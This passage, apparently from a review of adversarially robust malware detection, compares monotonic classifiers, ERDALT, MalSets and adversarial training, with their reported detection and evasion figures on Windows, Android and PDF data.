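For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000, so that the classifier never learned from scans made after the test period began. They compared the monotonic classifier with an ordinary one that used all the original features. They also built a combined detector that flags a program if either classifier does. All the detection rates below are at false positive rates close to 1%.

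| Test period begins | Ordinary | Monotonic | Combined | Share of malware that the combined detector's monotonic part catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 68.1% | 57.1% | 77.9% | 55.3% |
| July 2013 | 85.0% | 76.8% | 85.1% | 74.3% |
| November 2013 | 73.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 53.1% |
| February 2014 | 69.3% | 56.7% | 66.3% | 47.8% |
| June 2014 | 76.9% | 57.2% | 74.0% | 49.5% |
| Average | 74.6% | 61.9% | 75.2% | 56.0% |

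Incer and colleagues call the average difference of about 13 points between the ordinary and monotonic classifiers the "cost of security". The difference ranged from 8 points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014. The monotonic classifier had only half as many features and also had to obey the monotonicity constraint, and the experiment does not separate these two causes. An ordinary classifier trained on the reduced features would have shown how much each contributed.

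The 61.9% detection rate also holds under attack, as long as the attacker makes only the changes that Incer and colleagues considered easy. They did not run any attacks to confirm this, but their proof covers all of those changes.

The feature that the monotonic classifier used most often, by a wide margin, was a reputation score from the security company Symantec that reflects how often a program has run on other people's machines. Attackers can't easily improve this score, which makes it a good feature. But a detector without access to such data might do worse, so the figures are harder to apply to other detectors.

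When Incer and colleagues split 200,000 programs at random, ignoring dates, the monotonic classifier detected only about 50% of the malware at the same false positive rate. This is surprising because random splits normally make a detector look better. The smaller training set may explain the result, or some programs in the dated tests may have appeared in the training data through an earlier scan.

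Both classifiers quickly became outdated. The pair trained on data up to March 2013 detected 44% (monotonic) and 47% (ordinary) of malware in the June 2014 test, with false positive rates of around 4%. Retraining also matters for the guarantee, which assumes that attackers can only increase feature values. Malware often contains imports or file operations that it does not need, and a classifier may learn to treat these as suspicious. An attacker can remove them without breaking the malware. A classifier retrained on the altered malware has to rely on the features that remain.

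The combined detector offers the better trade-off. A false alarm from either part counts as a false alarm for the whole detector, so each part needs a stricter threshold. This lowers the monotonic part's average detection rate to 56.0%, from 61.9% when used alone. But detection of unmodified malware rises to 75.2%, about the same as for the ordinary classifier, and an attacker who completely defeats the ordinary part still has to evade the monotonic part. For a vendor that expects most malware not to target its model specifically, gaining 13 points of overall detection seems worth losing 6 points of guaranteed detection.

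Fleshman and colleagues instead suggest using the unconstrained model until there are signs of an attack, then switching to the constrained one. This would avoid the constrained model's extra false alarms when there is no attack, but it depends on noticing when one begins.

### When the features do not fit the proof

Fleshman and colleagues applied non-negative weights to MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. They trained it on two million files, then tried to disguise 1,000 malicious files by appending an unused section to each and using full knowledge of the model to choose its contents. The attack evaded ordinary MalConv on 95.4% of the files and the non-negative version on 0.6%.

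Accuracy without an attack fell from 94.1% to 89.4%. Nearly all the loss came from missed malware. The detection rate fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while precision hardly changed. A simpler model that adds up weights for six-byte sequences lost a similar amount of accuracy, falling from 95.5% to 91.1%, and the attack's success rate against it fell from 100% to zero.

The constraint can reduce accuracy much more in other applications. On two collections of email, it lowered a spam filter's accuracy from 99.7% to 93.6% and from 96.5% to 82.6%. On both, it stopped an attack that had evaded the ordinary filter every time by adding a few innocent words.

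In theory, the non-negative MalConv should have had an evasion rate of zero. Fleshman and colleagues traced the remaining 0.6% to the way MalConv handles files of different lengths. It fills the unused part of its input, up to about two million positions, with a special padding value. Malicious files in the training data were probably smaller on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending bytes to a file reduces its padding, and for a few small files this was enough to change the verdict. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues proposed preventing the network from learning anything from the padding value.

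Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022), in *MAL2GCN*, found a more general fault, of which the padding is one instance. Byte values are labels whose numerical order has no meaning to a program, so MalConv begins with an embedding layer, a table that replaces each byte value with eight learned numbers. The later layers may be monotonic in those numbers, but the table is not monotonic in the attacker's changes, because replacing one byte value with another may lower some of the eight numbers even when every entry in the table is non-negative.

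The proposed fix for padding covers only bytes appended after the end of the file. If the padding value corresponds to eight zeros and all other entries are non-negative, appended bytes can only raise the numbers. But an attacker can also overwrite unused bytes inside the file or insert bytes near the start. Inserted bytes shift everything after them, so a suspicious pattern may straddle two of MalConv's 500-byte windows and produce a weaker response in both.

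According to Kargarnovin and colleagues, three later studies had already evaded non-negative MalConv with appending attacks. In a harsher test of their own, they inserted harmless code that never runs into the source code of one malicious program and compiled 2,000 variants. Ordinary MalConv detected 7.15% of them and non-negative MalConv detected 0.08%. Kargarnovin and colleagues suspect that recompiling changed the byte sequences on which the constrained network relied. If so, adding code to the source also removed byte sequences from the compiled program. Because all the variants came from one program, the test shows that the defence can fail almost completely, but not how often it does.

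Kargarnovin and colleagues' own detector, Mal2GCN, uses features that fit the proof better. For each function in a program's code, it counts the uses of 500 system calls and 500 strings, then combines these counts along the graph of calls between functions. With ordinary weights it detected 40.05% of the 2,000 variants. With non-negative weights it detected all of them, while accuracy on unmodified files fell from 97.4% to 96.4%. The constraint had to cover the whole network. When they applied it only to the final layers, detection of the variants fell to 8.55%, worse than with no constraint.

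Mal2GCN's guarantee covers code that an attacker adds to existing functions, but not new functions. Adding calls or strings inside an existing function can only raise the counts. But Mal2GCN averages over all the functions in a program, so adding functions with low values can lower the average, as with the proportions in the previous section. Kargarnovin and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers can encrypt strings, pack the program or look up system calls only while it runs. These changes lower the counts, so the guarantee doesn't cover them either.

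EMBER's features fail the same condition, so the constraint did not improve robustness in the tests by Gimenez and colleagues. The robustness of boosted trees was 73.5% with the constraint and 75.0% without it, a difference of three files out of 200. The neural network did clearly worse with the constraint.

A monotonic classifier may even help an attacker who can lower feature values. Because its score never falls when a feature rises, lowering a feature always either reduces the score or leaves it unchanged. With an ordinary classifier, lowering a feature sometimes raises the score, and the attacker has to find out when this happens.

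### Use in a commercial product

Microsoft began using monotonic classifiers in its antivirus product in late 2018, within months of the paper by Incer and colleagues. Microsoft's researchers credit that paper as the inspiration, and they described the system in a 2019 post, *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad*. The first models were logistic regressions. When the software on a customer's machine finds an unfamiliar file, it sends a description of the file's features to Microsoft's servers, where various classifiers score the file.

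By the time of the post, Microsoft had three monotonic classifiers, each meant to catch different kinds of attack. They run alongside the ordinary models because they detect less malware on their own. One of them blocked malware that the other models missed on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is the best available evidence that the constraint is useful against real attackers, though it is the vendor's own figure. Microsoft did not publish the classifier's false positive rate, and the other models may have missed some of those files without any deliberate attempt at evasion.

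Microsoft's main example is signed malware. Some attackers pose as legitimate businesses to obtain certificates, then sign their malware so that it looks trustworthy. LockerGoga, ransomware that hit industrial companies in early 2019, carried such a valid signature. An ordinary model may count the signature in the file's favour, whereas Microsoft's monotonic models ignore it. Incer and colleagues had kept as evidence only the signatures of well-known signers with a long clean record. This rule would exclude a certificate in the name of a newly registered company, but not one stolen from a trusted firm.

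A further model, called a stacked ensemble, combines all the classifiers' scores into a verdict. The guarantee may not extend to that verdict, depending on how the ensemble combines the scores. In the combined detector of Incer and colleagues, a high score from the monotonic part is enough to flag a file. If an ensemble instead weighs that score against the others, an attacker may still change the verdict by lowering the ordinary models' scores. Microsoft has not said which method it uses, but the unique blocks show that a monotonic model can at least sometimes get a file blocked when the others miss it.

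Microsoft still appears to use these models. The July 2025 version of its Defender Antivirus documentation lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among those that analyse suspicious files on Microsoft's servers, but gives no newer figures for how much malware they catch.

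## Recovering the accuracy that monotonic classifiers lose

Two recent designs change the input to the monotonic part of a detector to try to recover some of the detection that monotonic classifiers lose. ERDALT, from Gimenez and colleagues, learns combinations of features whose values known attacks cannot lower. MalSets, from Herzog and colleagues, runs an unconstrained network on each feature of an app separately and applies the monotonic constraint only after merging the results.

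### Every robust detector has a monotonic form

Monotonicity would be a bad bargain if it ruled out some detector that is both accurate and robust. Gimenez and colleagues prove that it doesn't, provided the defender can process the features first. Let f be a classifier that resists every attack in a threat model M, and let φ extract its features. Then there are functions g and h such that, for every program P,

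f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P)))),

and h followed by f is a monotonic classifier. Here g turns the original features into new ones, and the monotonic classifier works on those.

The function g ranks feature vectors by the score that f gives them and replaces each vector with numbers that rise with its rank. The function h turns those numbers back into any vector of the same rank. Higher numbers then always mean a higher score, so the new classifier is monotonic. If no attack can move a program down the ranking, none can lower its new features.

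The published proof has a gap at this last step. Gimenez and colleagues define robustness by the verdict alone, so an attack may still lower a robust detector's score and move the program down the ranking. Ranking the vectors by verdict instead of score closes the gap. There are then only two ranks, benign and malicious, and no attack can move a program down because none can turn a robust detector's malicious verdict into a benign one. The rewritten detector gives the same verdicts as the original.

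The repair also shows that the theorem offers little in practice, because the new feature can simply be the output of the robust detector, which the defender would already need to have. The theorem guarantees that suitable features exist whenever a good robust detector does, but it gives no way to find them. It does help locate the problem, because if a monotonic classifier does badly where a robust detector could do well, the features are at fault.

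### Learning combinations that attacks cannot lower

Suppose Windows offers two calls, A and B, that open a file equally well. A program uses A three times and never uses B, so its counts are (3, 0). If an attacker replaces one use of A with B, the counts become (2, 1). Neither count is safe on its own, but their sum is, because it stays at 3. Incer and colleagues used the same idea when they merged static and dynamic imports by hand. ERDALT is meant to find such combinations from examples of attacks.

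It does this with a linear layer between the features and a monotonic network. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of features, such as aA + bB. Replacing A with B changes this output by b − a, and the reverse swap changes it by a − b. Neither change may be negative, so a must equal b. If the attacker can also add calls of either kind, a and b can't be negative. That leaves only A + B and its positive multiples.

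Some changes lower one feature without raising another. For example, malware that hides the names of the functions it uses removes them from the import table without adding anything the detector measures. Any positive weight on such a feature is unsafe, so the layer has to give it a weight of zero.

During training, ERDALT minimises the ordinary classification error together with two penalties. The first applies whenever a known attack change produces a negative output from the linear layer. The second discourages the layer from mixing features except where mixing helps.

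Because the layer is linear, the effects of successive changes add up. Write L for the layer and δ₁, …, δₙ for the changes that an attacker makes to the features. Then

L(δ₁ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

as long as each term is at least zero. The layer's outputs therefore never fall, and the monotonic network above it never lowers the score. The guarantee covers any number of changes in any order, including sequences that nobody tried during training.

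However, ERDALT relies on the strong assumption that the set of possible changes is finite and that the defender knows all of them during training. This requires a given edit to change the features in the same way in every file, or at least in a limited number of ways. Replacing one call with another does this, but edits that alter proportions do not. Appending 10,000 bytes can halve the share of a byte value in a 10,000-byte file, but lowers it by only about a tenth in a 100,000-byte file. EMBER's byte histograms consist of such shares, so the assumption fails for the features on which Gimenez and colleagues tested ERDALT. Training also penalises negative outputs without forbidding them. Gimenez and colleagues accordingly describe ERDALT as "empirically robust", with no certificate for attacks missing from its examples.

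### ERDALT against simpler defences

Gimenez and colleagues gave several defences the same 1,033 attack examples and tested them on EMBER features, using the eight attacks and 200 malware samples from their earlier experiment. The simplest defence, automatic feature selection, compares each attacked program with its original and discards every feature whose value fell in any example. Adversarial training adds the attacked programs to the training data. The researchers also tested ERDALT, both alone and combined with adversarial training.

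| Defence | Model | AUC without defence | AUC with defence | Robustness without defence | Robustness with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic selection | Random forest | 96.2% | 95.2% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Automatic selection | Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Automatic selection | Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 92.7% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 96.2% | 97.6% | 81.0% | about 95% |
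| Adversarial training | Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 97.6% | 75.0% | about 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 91.6% | 93.0% | 82.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 91.6% | 85.5% | 82.0% | 100% |

Automatic feature selection stopped every attack and lowered the random forest's AUC by only one point. With the 40 features that experts chose manually, the random forest had a slightly lower AUC (94.6%) and robustness (98.5%). For monotonic trees, the automatically selected features gave an AUC 10.5 points higher than the manual ones, and neither set allowed any evasions.

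This comparison gives the automatic method an advantage, though, because its attack examples apparently came from the same toolkit as the test attacks. The method could therefore remove exactly the features that those attacks lower. The experts chose their features to withstand any attacker who lacks the source code, whereas an edit outside the toolkit might lower some of the features that automatic selection kept. The automatic method also needs expertise, since someone who knows the file format well had to write edits that leave the malware working.

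ERDALT's results look less impressive. Its neural network missed 8 of the 200 samples, against about 10 for the models with adversarial training, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few samples. Its AUC was 4.6 points lower than theirs. Part of that gap comes from the choice of model, because the neural network was weaker than the trees to begin with, and the paper has no result for a neural network with adversarial training alone. Help Net Security reported that ERDALT outperformed adversarial training, but these figures do not support that claim. Aditya Sood, a practitioner interviewed in the same article, recommends treating ERDALT as one additional layer of defence.

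Adding adversarial training to ERDALT stopped all the attacks but cut AUC to 85.5%. The random forest with automatic selection was just as robust in this test, and its AUC was almost ten points higher, so a defender who has attack examples would do better to start with the forest. However, the forest has no robustness guarantee. The monotonic trees have one for changes that never lower the selected features, but their AUC is 8.5 points lower than the forest's.

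Gimenez and colleagues also removed ERDALT's parts one at a time:

| Version of the neural network | AUC | Evasions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No linear layer, no monotonicity | 91.6% | 36 |
| Linear layer only | 94.3% | 18 |
| Monotonicity only | 87.4% | 57 |
| Both | 93.0% | 8 |

This is the best evidence in the paper for the idea behind ERDALT. Monotonicity had made the network worse on the raw EMBER features, but with the linear layer, monotonicity more than halved the remaining evasions and lowered AUC by 1.3 points. The linear layer alone also raised AUC, but Gimenez and colleagues do not explain why.

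ERDALT's use of EMBER's byte features is questionable. Automatic selection discarded all of them as fragile, along with 98% of the string features. ERDALT kept 85% of the byte features and 94% of the string features by combining them, which Gimenez and colleagues count as an advantage. But appending content pulls each byte value's share of the file towards its share of the added content. A weighted sum of these shares can withstand every possible addition only if all its weights are equal, and then it is the same for every file, because the shares always add up to 1. Any more useful combination must rely on what the example attacks appended, or on another feature that increases when content is added, such as file size. An attacker who appends something different may be able to lower the combination's value. The paper does not report testing this.

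### Why a maximum resists dilution

MalSets is designed to avoid the weakness of sums shown in the DREBIN example. A standard neural network for DREBIN features learns a number for each feature in each of the network's internal channels. In each channel, it adds up the numbers for all the features present. One channel might respond to signs that an app secretly sends text messages.

Suppose a malicious app has three features that contribute 2.0, 0.8 and −0.3 to this channel, for a sum of 2.5. If the attacker adds six harmless features that contribute −0.4 each, the sum falls to 0.1. If the channel records the maximum instead, it stays at 2.0, because adding a feature can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged.

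Summing contributions can mislead a classifier even when none of them is negative. One contribution of 2.0 and twenty contributions of 0.1 have the same sum, so a large harmless app with many faintly suspicious features can look like an app with one highly suspicious feature. The maximum contribution distinguishes them, since it is 0.1 for the first app and 2.0 for the second. Herzog and colleagues relate this to multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which a collection counts as positive if at least one item in it is positive. Malware fits this description fairly well, since one harmful component makes an app malicious no matter how many harmless ones it contains.

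Taking the maximum does not make a detector robust by itself, because some channels respond to signs of harmless apps and the final layer may give these channels negative weights. Suppose a suspicious channel has a value of 2.0 and a weight of +1, while a benign channel has a value of 0.5 and a weight of −1. The score is 1.5, above a threshold of 1. If the attacker adds a feature that raises the benign channel to 2.0, the score drops to zero. When Herzog and colleagues attacked a detector of this kind, the share of active channels that pointed towards malware did not change, but the share that pointed towards benign apps rose from 63% to 71%. This was enough for the strongest attack to evade the detector 96.5% of the time.

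MalSets therefore also forbids negative weights in the final layer. If S is the set of features in an app and φⱼ(s) is the number that feature s contributes to channel j, the detector computes

rⱼ(S) = the maximum of φⱼ(s) over all s in S,

f(S) = w₁r₁(S) + … + wₙrₙ(S) + b, with no negative w.

Adding features can only raise each rⱼ or leave it unchanged, and the same then holds for f.

MalSets applies the constraint only to this last step, whereas the monotonic networks of the previous section could have no negative weights in any layer. The network that computes φ can have any weights because it processes each feature separately, so adding a feature doesn't change the values computed for the others. An ordinary network processes features together. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the output layer of DeepDrebin, a neural network for DREBIN features, the strongest attack still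 evaded it every time, because added features could cancel evidence in the earlier layers.

### Features that appear after training

Most detectors for DREBIN features work from a list of strings fixed at training time, often the 10,000 most informative, and ignore the rest. In the Android data that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year. A list of 10,000 covered only about 27% of the strings in a typical app from the test period. (It did hardly better in the training year, at 28%, so most of the loss comes from the shortness of the list.)

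MalSets passes every string through a text encoder instead of using a list. The encoder is a ready-made model that turns each string into a fixed set of 3,072 values. Similar strings get similar values, so the network can respond sensibly to a permission or component name that was not in its training data.

More features should help a monotonic detector in particular, because fewer benign apps then have every feature of a malicious one. With the list of 10,000 strings, 32% of the malware had a benign counterpart of this kind, compared with 14% with a list of 100,000 and 3% with every string included. The 3% figure probably overstates the benefit, because component names and web addresses are often unique to one app. Such strings distinguish that app from all others but do little to help the detector classify new apps.

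The encoder doesn't need to be sophisticated. Herzog and colleagues used a 2024 model from OpenAI. Because it was newer than much of the test data, they also tried three encoders older than any of that data, using the detector without the constraint. One of these only hashed short runs of characters and was not trained on language. At their best settings, all three matched or slightly outperformed the OpenAI model.

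### Thirty months of Android apps

The test used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024. They come from an extended version of the Hypercube dataset. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) designed Hypercube in *Beyond the TESSERACT* to remove biases that make detectors look better than they are. About one app in ten counts as malicious, meaning that at least two antivirus products flag it.

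Scores on this dataset are low for every detector. Chow and colleagues measured average F1 scores between 27 and 46 out of 100 for five well-known detectors on apps from 2021 to 2023. When malware made up 42% of the apps instead of 10%, the same detectors scored between 55 and 61. When the benign apps came from one market and the malware from others, F1 rose above 80 for all five. It fell below 10 when the markets were swapped in the test data, so the detectors had largely learned to recognise where an app came from. The scores in the high nineties that are common in older papers are therefore not a suitable standard for judging results on MalSets.

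Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021, used the first half of 2022 to set its parameters, and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, they updated the detector with correct labels for the 400 apps it was least certain about, which a team of analysts might supply in practice.

Five attackers inserted pieces of benign apps into the malware, up to 100 pieces per app. The weakest drew pieces at random and knew nothing about the detector. Another drew at random, but only from pieces that added features the detector uses. Two observed the detector's scores and kept the pieces that helped. The strongest, based on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, knew the model completely. To test at this scale, Herzog and colleagues added the recorded effect of each piece to an app's features instead of rebuilding the app.

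| Detector | F1 without an attack | Evasion by the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets design without the constraint | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 43.6 | 100% |
| **MalSets** | **38.4** | **0%** |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% |
| DREBIN | 30.5 | 100% |
| Monotonic trees | 23.9 | 0% |
| DREBIN with non-negative weights | 23.6 | 0% |
| DeepDrebin with non-negative weights | 13.1 | 0% |

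MalSets performs far better than the other detectors that no attacker evaded. It beats the monotonic trees, an adaptation of the classifier by Incer and colleagues, by 14.5 points, and does about as well as a random forest, which has no protection against evasion. The zeros in the last column follow from the mathematics, so they confirm that the implementation is correct but are not independent evidence of robustness.

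Even so, a vendor could not rely solely on a detector with an F1 score of 38.4. A detector that caught 38 of 100 malicious apps and raised 62 false alarms would have an F1 score of 38.

The constraint lowers the score by 9.7 points, from 48.1 to 38.4. Whether it is worth that loss depends on how many attackers there are and how fast the defender learns about them. If attackers modify all the malware and the detector never sees the modified apps in training, MalSets outperforms its unconstrained version against all five attackers. The unconstrained version's F1 drops to 29.2 against the attacker with no knowledge and to 2.3 against the one with full knowledge.

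Retraining narrows the gap between the unconstrained version and MalSets. In a further test, the strongest attacker modified all malware from January 2022 onwards, and the modified apps were among those that analysts could label each month. The unconstrained version's score recovered to 36.7, 1.7 points behind MalSets. It fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept modifying each app until the detector classified it as benign with enough confidence that the app was not selected for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4 in both cases. The unconstrained version may be the better choice for a defender with good analysts and few determined attackers.

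### Where the accuracy came from

Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets gives up the smallest share of its F1 for robustness. The monotonicity constraint lowers its F1 by 20.2%, compared with 22.8% for DREBIN, 37.2% for boosted trees and 64.9% for DeepDrebin. But DREBIN loses fewer points than MalSets, 6.9 against 9.7. MalSets is ahead mainly because its F1 is much higher before the constraint is applied.

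The maximum also contributes less than the argument for it suggests. When Herzog and colleagues put a sum back in its place and kept the rest of MalSets, F1 fell by only 2.1 points, to 36.3, and there were still no evasions. The network's outputs for each feature are never negative, so a sum of them can't fall either. With a linear final layer, this version is in fact DREBIN's weighted sum with non-negative weights. The sums can change places:

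w₁ Σ φ₁(s) + … + wₙ Σ φₙ(s) = Σ (w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)),

where Σ runs over the features s in the app. The bracket on the right is a single non-negative weight for each feature. Yet DREBIN with non-negative weights scored 23.6, almost 13 points lower. The difference must lie in how the weights come about. MalSets computes them from the text of each feature, covers all the strings, and has a different training and updating procedure. No experiment separates these causes, but training evidently matters a good deal. With DeepDrebin's training settings, the F1 of MalSets on the months used for tuning fell from 76.9 to 65.8.

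The maximum has a larger effect in the otherwise identical design without the constraint, where it raised F1 from 37.8 to 48.1 and reduced evasion by the attacker who knew nothing from 91.9% to 46.9%.

The text encoder is not essential to the result either. A version with the maximum, the constraint and a fixed list of 100,000 strings scored 40.5, 2.1 points better than MalSets. However, MalSets's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 6.7 against 8.6 for the version with the long list, on a measure where lower is better. This matters if analysts use the confidence to decide which apps to examine. With the encoder, the defender also does not have to choose a list and renew it as it ages. The longer list helped the monotonic trees too, but raised their score only from 23.9 to 28.2.

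### Changes outside the guarantee

MalSets protects only against added features. In the example above, an attacker who could replace the feature that contributed 2.0 would lower the channel's maximum to 0.8. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove features but leave removal out of their threat model. They also state that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features, but this doesn't follow, because a feature common in benign apps may well supply the maximum in some channel, and removing it could then lower the score.

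Obfuscation has a similar effect. If an attacker encrypts a suspicious string or hides a call until the app runs, the original feature disappears, and the text encoder may get no useful information from whatever replaces it. Chow and colleagues note that real attackers already use obfuscation and packing to evade Android detectors.

The approach also covers less of a detector's input for other file types. DREBIN's input is entirely a set of strings, but a Windows detector combines a set of imported functions with header values and byte histograms. Herzog and colleagues expect their method to work on the imported functions but did not test it there. For the rest of the input, a defender would still need features like those that ERDALT or an expert tries to find.

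Finally, an attacker may target the training data. MalSets updates every month on 400 newly labelled apps. The attacker could publish harmless apps full of features typical of malware and wait for analysts to label them benign, which would teach the detector to give those features little weight. Monotonicity keeps the weights in the final layer from becoming negative, but it does not stop them from shrinking towards zero.

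## Training only against changes that keep malware working

A monotonic detector withstands any number of additions but gives no protection against replacements or removals. Adversarial training can defend against all three. The defender attacks the detector during training, labels the resulting variants as malicious, and trains on them along with the original files. What the detector learns depends on the changes made in these simulated attacks, and expert knowledge can restrict them to those that leave real malware working.

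The training objective has a maximum inside a minimum:

min over w of the average of [ max of ℓ(f_w(x′), y) over all x′ in Δ(z) ],

where the average runs over the training files z and their labels y. The loss ℓ is large when the model f_w is confidently wrong. The inner maximum picks the variant x′ of each file on which the model does worst, and the outer minimum adjusts the model's weights w to reduce the loss on those variants.

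For images, Δ(z) is the ball of changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For malware, it should contain the vector φ(T(z)) for every sequence of edits T that the attacker can make without breaking the program. For a benign file, it can contain only the file's own vector, since attackers gain nothing by making harmless software look malicious.

Suppose a malicious file scores 0.9, and an attacker can turn it into working variants that score 0.7 and 0.2. The ball around the file's feature vector may contain neither variant, but it may contain a vector that scores 0.05 and belongs to no working program. Training on the ball raises that vector's score and may leave the 0.2 variant undetected.

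### Why one round is not enough

Nobody can usually compute the inner maximum exactly, so training relies on the variants that some attack happens to find. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, describe the procedure for Windows files:

1. Train a detector on the original files.
2. Attack it with every malicious training file, and keep the working variants that evade it.
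3. Retrain on the original files plus all the variants found so far, labelled as malicious.
4. Attack the new detector, starting again from the original malware, and repeat until the attack finds nothing new or the rounds run out.

They compared this with stopping after a single retraining. They trained a separate random forest detector on EMBER features for each of three malware families. The table gives the share of malware that evaded each version.

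| Family | Ordinary training | One retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

For DCRat, the attack found 155 evasive variants in each of three rounds, so blocking one way of evading the detector had evidently left others open. After that, the attack found none.

The experiment was small, with 250 malicious and 250 benign files per family. Judging from the reported percentages, each test set had about 50 malicious files, so the true evasion rate could be around 6% even where none evaded detection. Jurečková and colleagues also report that evading the final Strab detector took 3,118 queries on average, a hundred times as many as before, but that average must come from the one file that succeeded. They chose the three families because the attack worked well on them, and they used the same attack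 for training and testing.

The procedure also needs evasive variants to train on. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a malicious file may have few or no feasible variants that evade a given detector. This makes the file harder to disguise from that detector, but it also leaves few training examples when a defender has only a few samples of a new malware campaign.

### Cheap attacks and realistic ones

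Producing working malware variants is slow. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) timed an attack that edits Windows files and runs each one in a sandbox to check that it still works. It took about 45 seconds per variant. A standard gradient attack, which changes the feature vector directly, took 0.002 seconds. If the fast attack were good enough for training, defenders could skip most of the expert work.

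Researchers trained random forests on 1,500 variants from each of four attacks, then tested the forests against the attack on real files. One of the feature-space attacks followed rules taken from the file format. For example, the number of individual imports recorded could not exceed the total number of imports.

| Variants used in training | Accuracy without an attack | Malware still detected under the realistic attack |
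|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| Gradient attack on features | 90.6% | 76.8% |
| Search on features, no rules | 90.7% | 75.4% |
| Search on features, with format rules | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Edits to real files | 91.2% | 95.2% |

Only training on the real files helped, and using four times as many unrealistic variants made no difference. Variants that obeyed the format rules didn't help either, although each took 36 seconds to make, almost as long as a working file. Such rules exclude some impossible vectors but don't ensure that the rest resemble what an attacker would produce. The feature-space attacks made much smaller changes than the real attack and moved the vectors in different directions.

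Dyrmishi and colleagues got the opposite result for network traffic from botnets, which are groups of infected machines under common control. On all three datasets, training on the gradient attack gave complete protection against a realistic attack. Both attacks changed the same feature most and pushed the vectors in nearly the same direction. An unrealistic attack can therefore be a good substitute for a realistic one, but the defender needs a realistic attack to check whether it is.

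The Android results in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) agree with the Windows result. Retraining on attacks on real apps protected against such attacks, but retraining on feature-space attacks did not.

Chen and colleagues also describe a realistic attacker, grading features by how hard they are to change and letting the easier ones change more. In one of their illustrations, a rule trained on the assumption that all features can change equally seems to classify 75% of examples correctly under attack. Its accuracy falls to 50% when the attacker can change some features more than others, while a rule trained for those unequal ranges classifies every example correctly. Their training method does not generate attacked examples, because the exact attack on tree models can take up to an hour per example. They also cite earlier work in which training trees against attackers who change few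 features made the trees weaker against attackers limited by the total size of their changes.

A badly chosen limit can therefore do harm. But cost grades still describe the attacker in feature space, as did the format rules that failed to help on Windows files. The test on Twitter spam also does not show whether cost grades would protect a malware detector.

### Features that malware has to keep

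A little expert knowledge can make a feature-space attack much more useful for training. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied PDF detectors in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. In a PDF that attacks through an embedded script, the path to that script is likely to be conserved.

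Tong and colleagues found these features by experiment. They deleted each object in a malicious PDF in turn and opened the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour persisted, the corresponding feature was not conserved. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a benign file and tested again. Some features were conserved in one file but not in another, so the team dropped any feature that failed the test at least three times as often as it passed, along with the features that depended on it.

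Only 8 of the 6,087 features in one PDF detector were conserved, meaning that attackers could not change them without breaking the malware. They concerned embedded scripts, actions that run when the document opens, and basic parts such as its pages. Statistics alone would not have identified them. When Tong and colleagues had a linear model select the eight most useful features for classification, only three were conserved, and all eight conserved features appeared only when the model kept 510. Many features that separate malicious from benign PDFs reflect attackers' careless habits, such as leaving the author field empty, which are easy to correct.

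For training, Tong and colleagues used a simulated attacker who looks for the vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²,

where x₀ is the original vector and λ sets the penalty for large changes. They then added one condition, that every conserved feature must keep its original value. The table shows how many of 100 malicious PDFs resisted a realistic attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects and checks the result in a sandbox.

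| Detector and its features | Ordinary training | Feature-space attack | Feature-space attack, conserved features fixed | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, 6,087 structural paths | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost, 961 merged paths | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, 135 numerical content features | 2 | 100 | not defined | 96 |
| PDFRate, the same features as yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

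Training on the unrestricted feature-space attack worked poorly for the two detectors that use document structure. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the attacker model, which did not account for what malware needs to work. It could switch off the paths through which the malicious script runs, producing training examples that no working malware would match. Holding a handful of features fixed corrected much of the problem.

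They do not explain why the same training worked for the content-based detector, which counts keywords and records properties such as file size. The evidence is also weaker than it appears from the table, because the yes-or-no version already resisted every attack before any hardening, which leaves only one detector as evidence. Hardening that detector reduced its AUC from above 99.9% to slightly below 99%, and it detected markedly less malware at false positive rates under 1.5%. For the yes-or-no version, holding the conserved features fixed recovered most of the detection lost to feature-space training at low false positive rates.

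Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the features that involve scripts, the ones an expert would naturally pick. This did better than the full set for SL2013 (100 files against 87) but much worse for Hidost (53 against 100). The automatic procedure seems safer, but it still depends on a parser that can take malicious PDFs apart and a sandbox that reliably recognises their behaviour.

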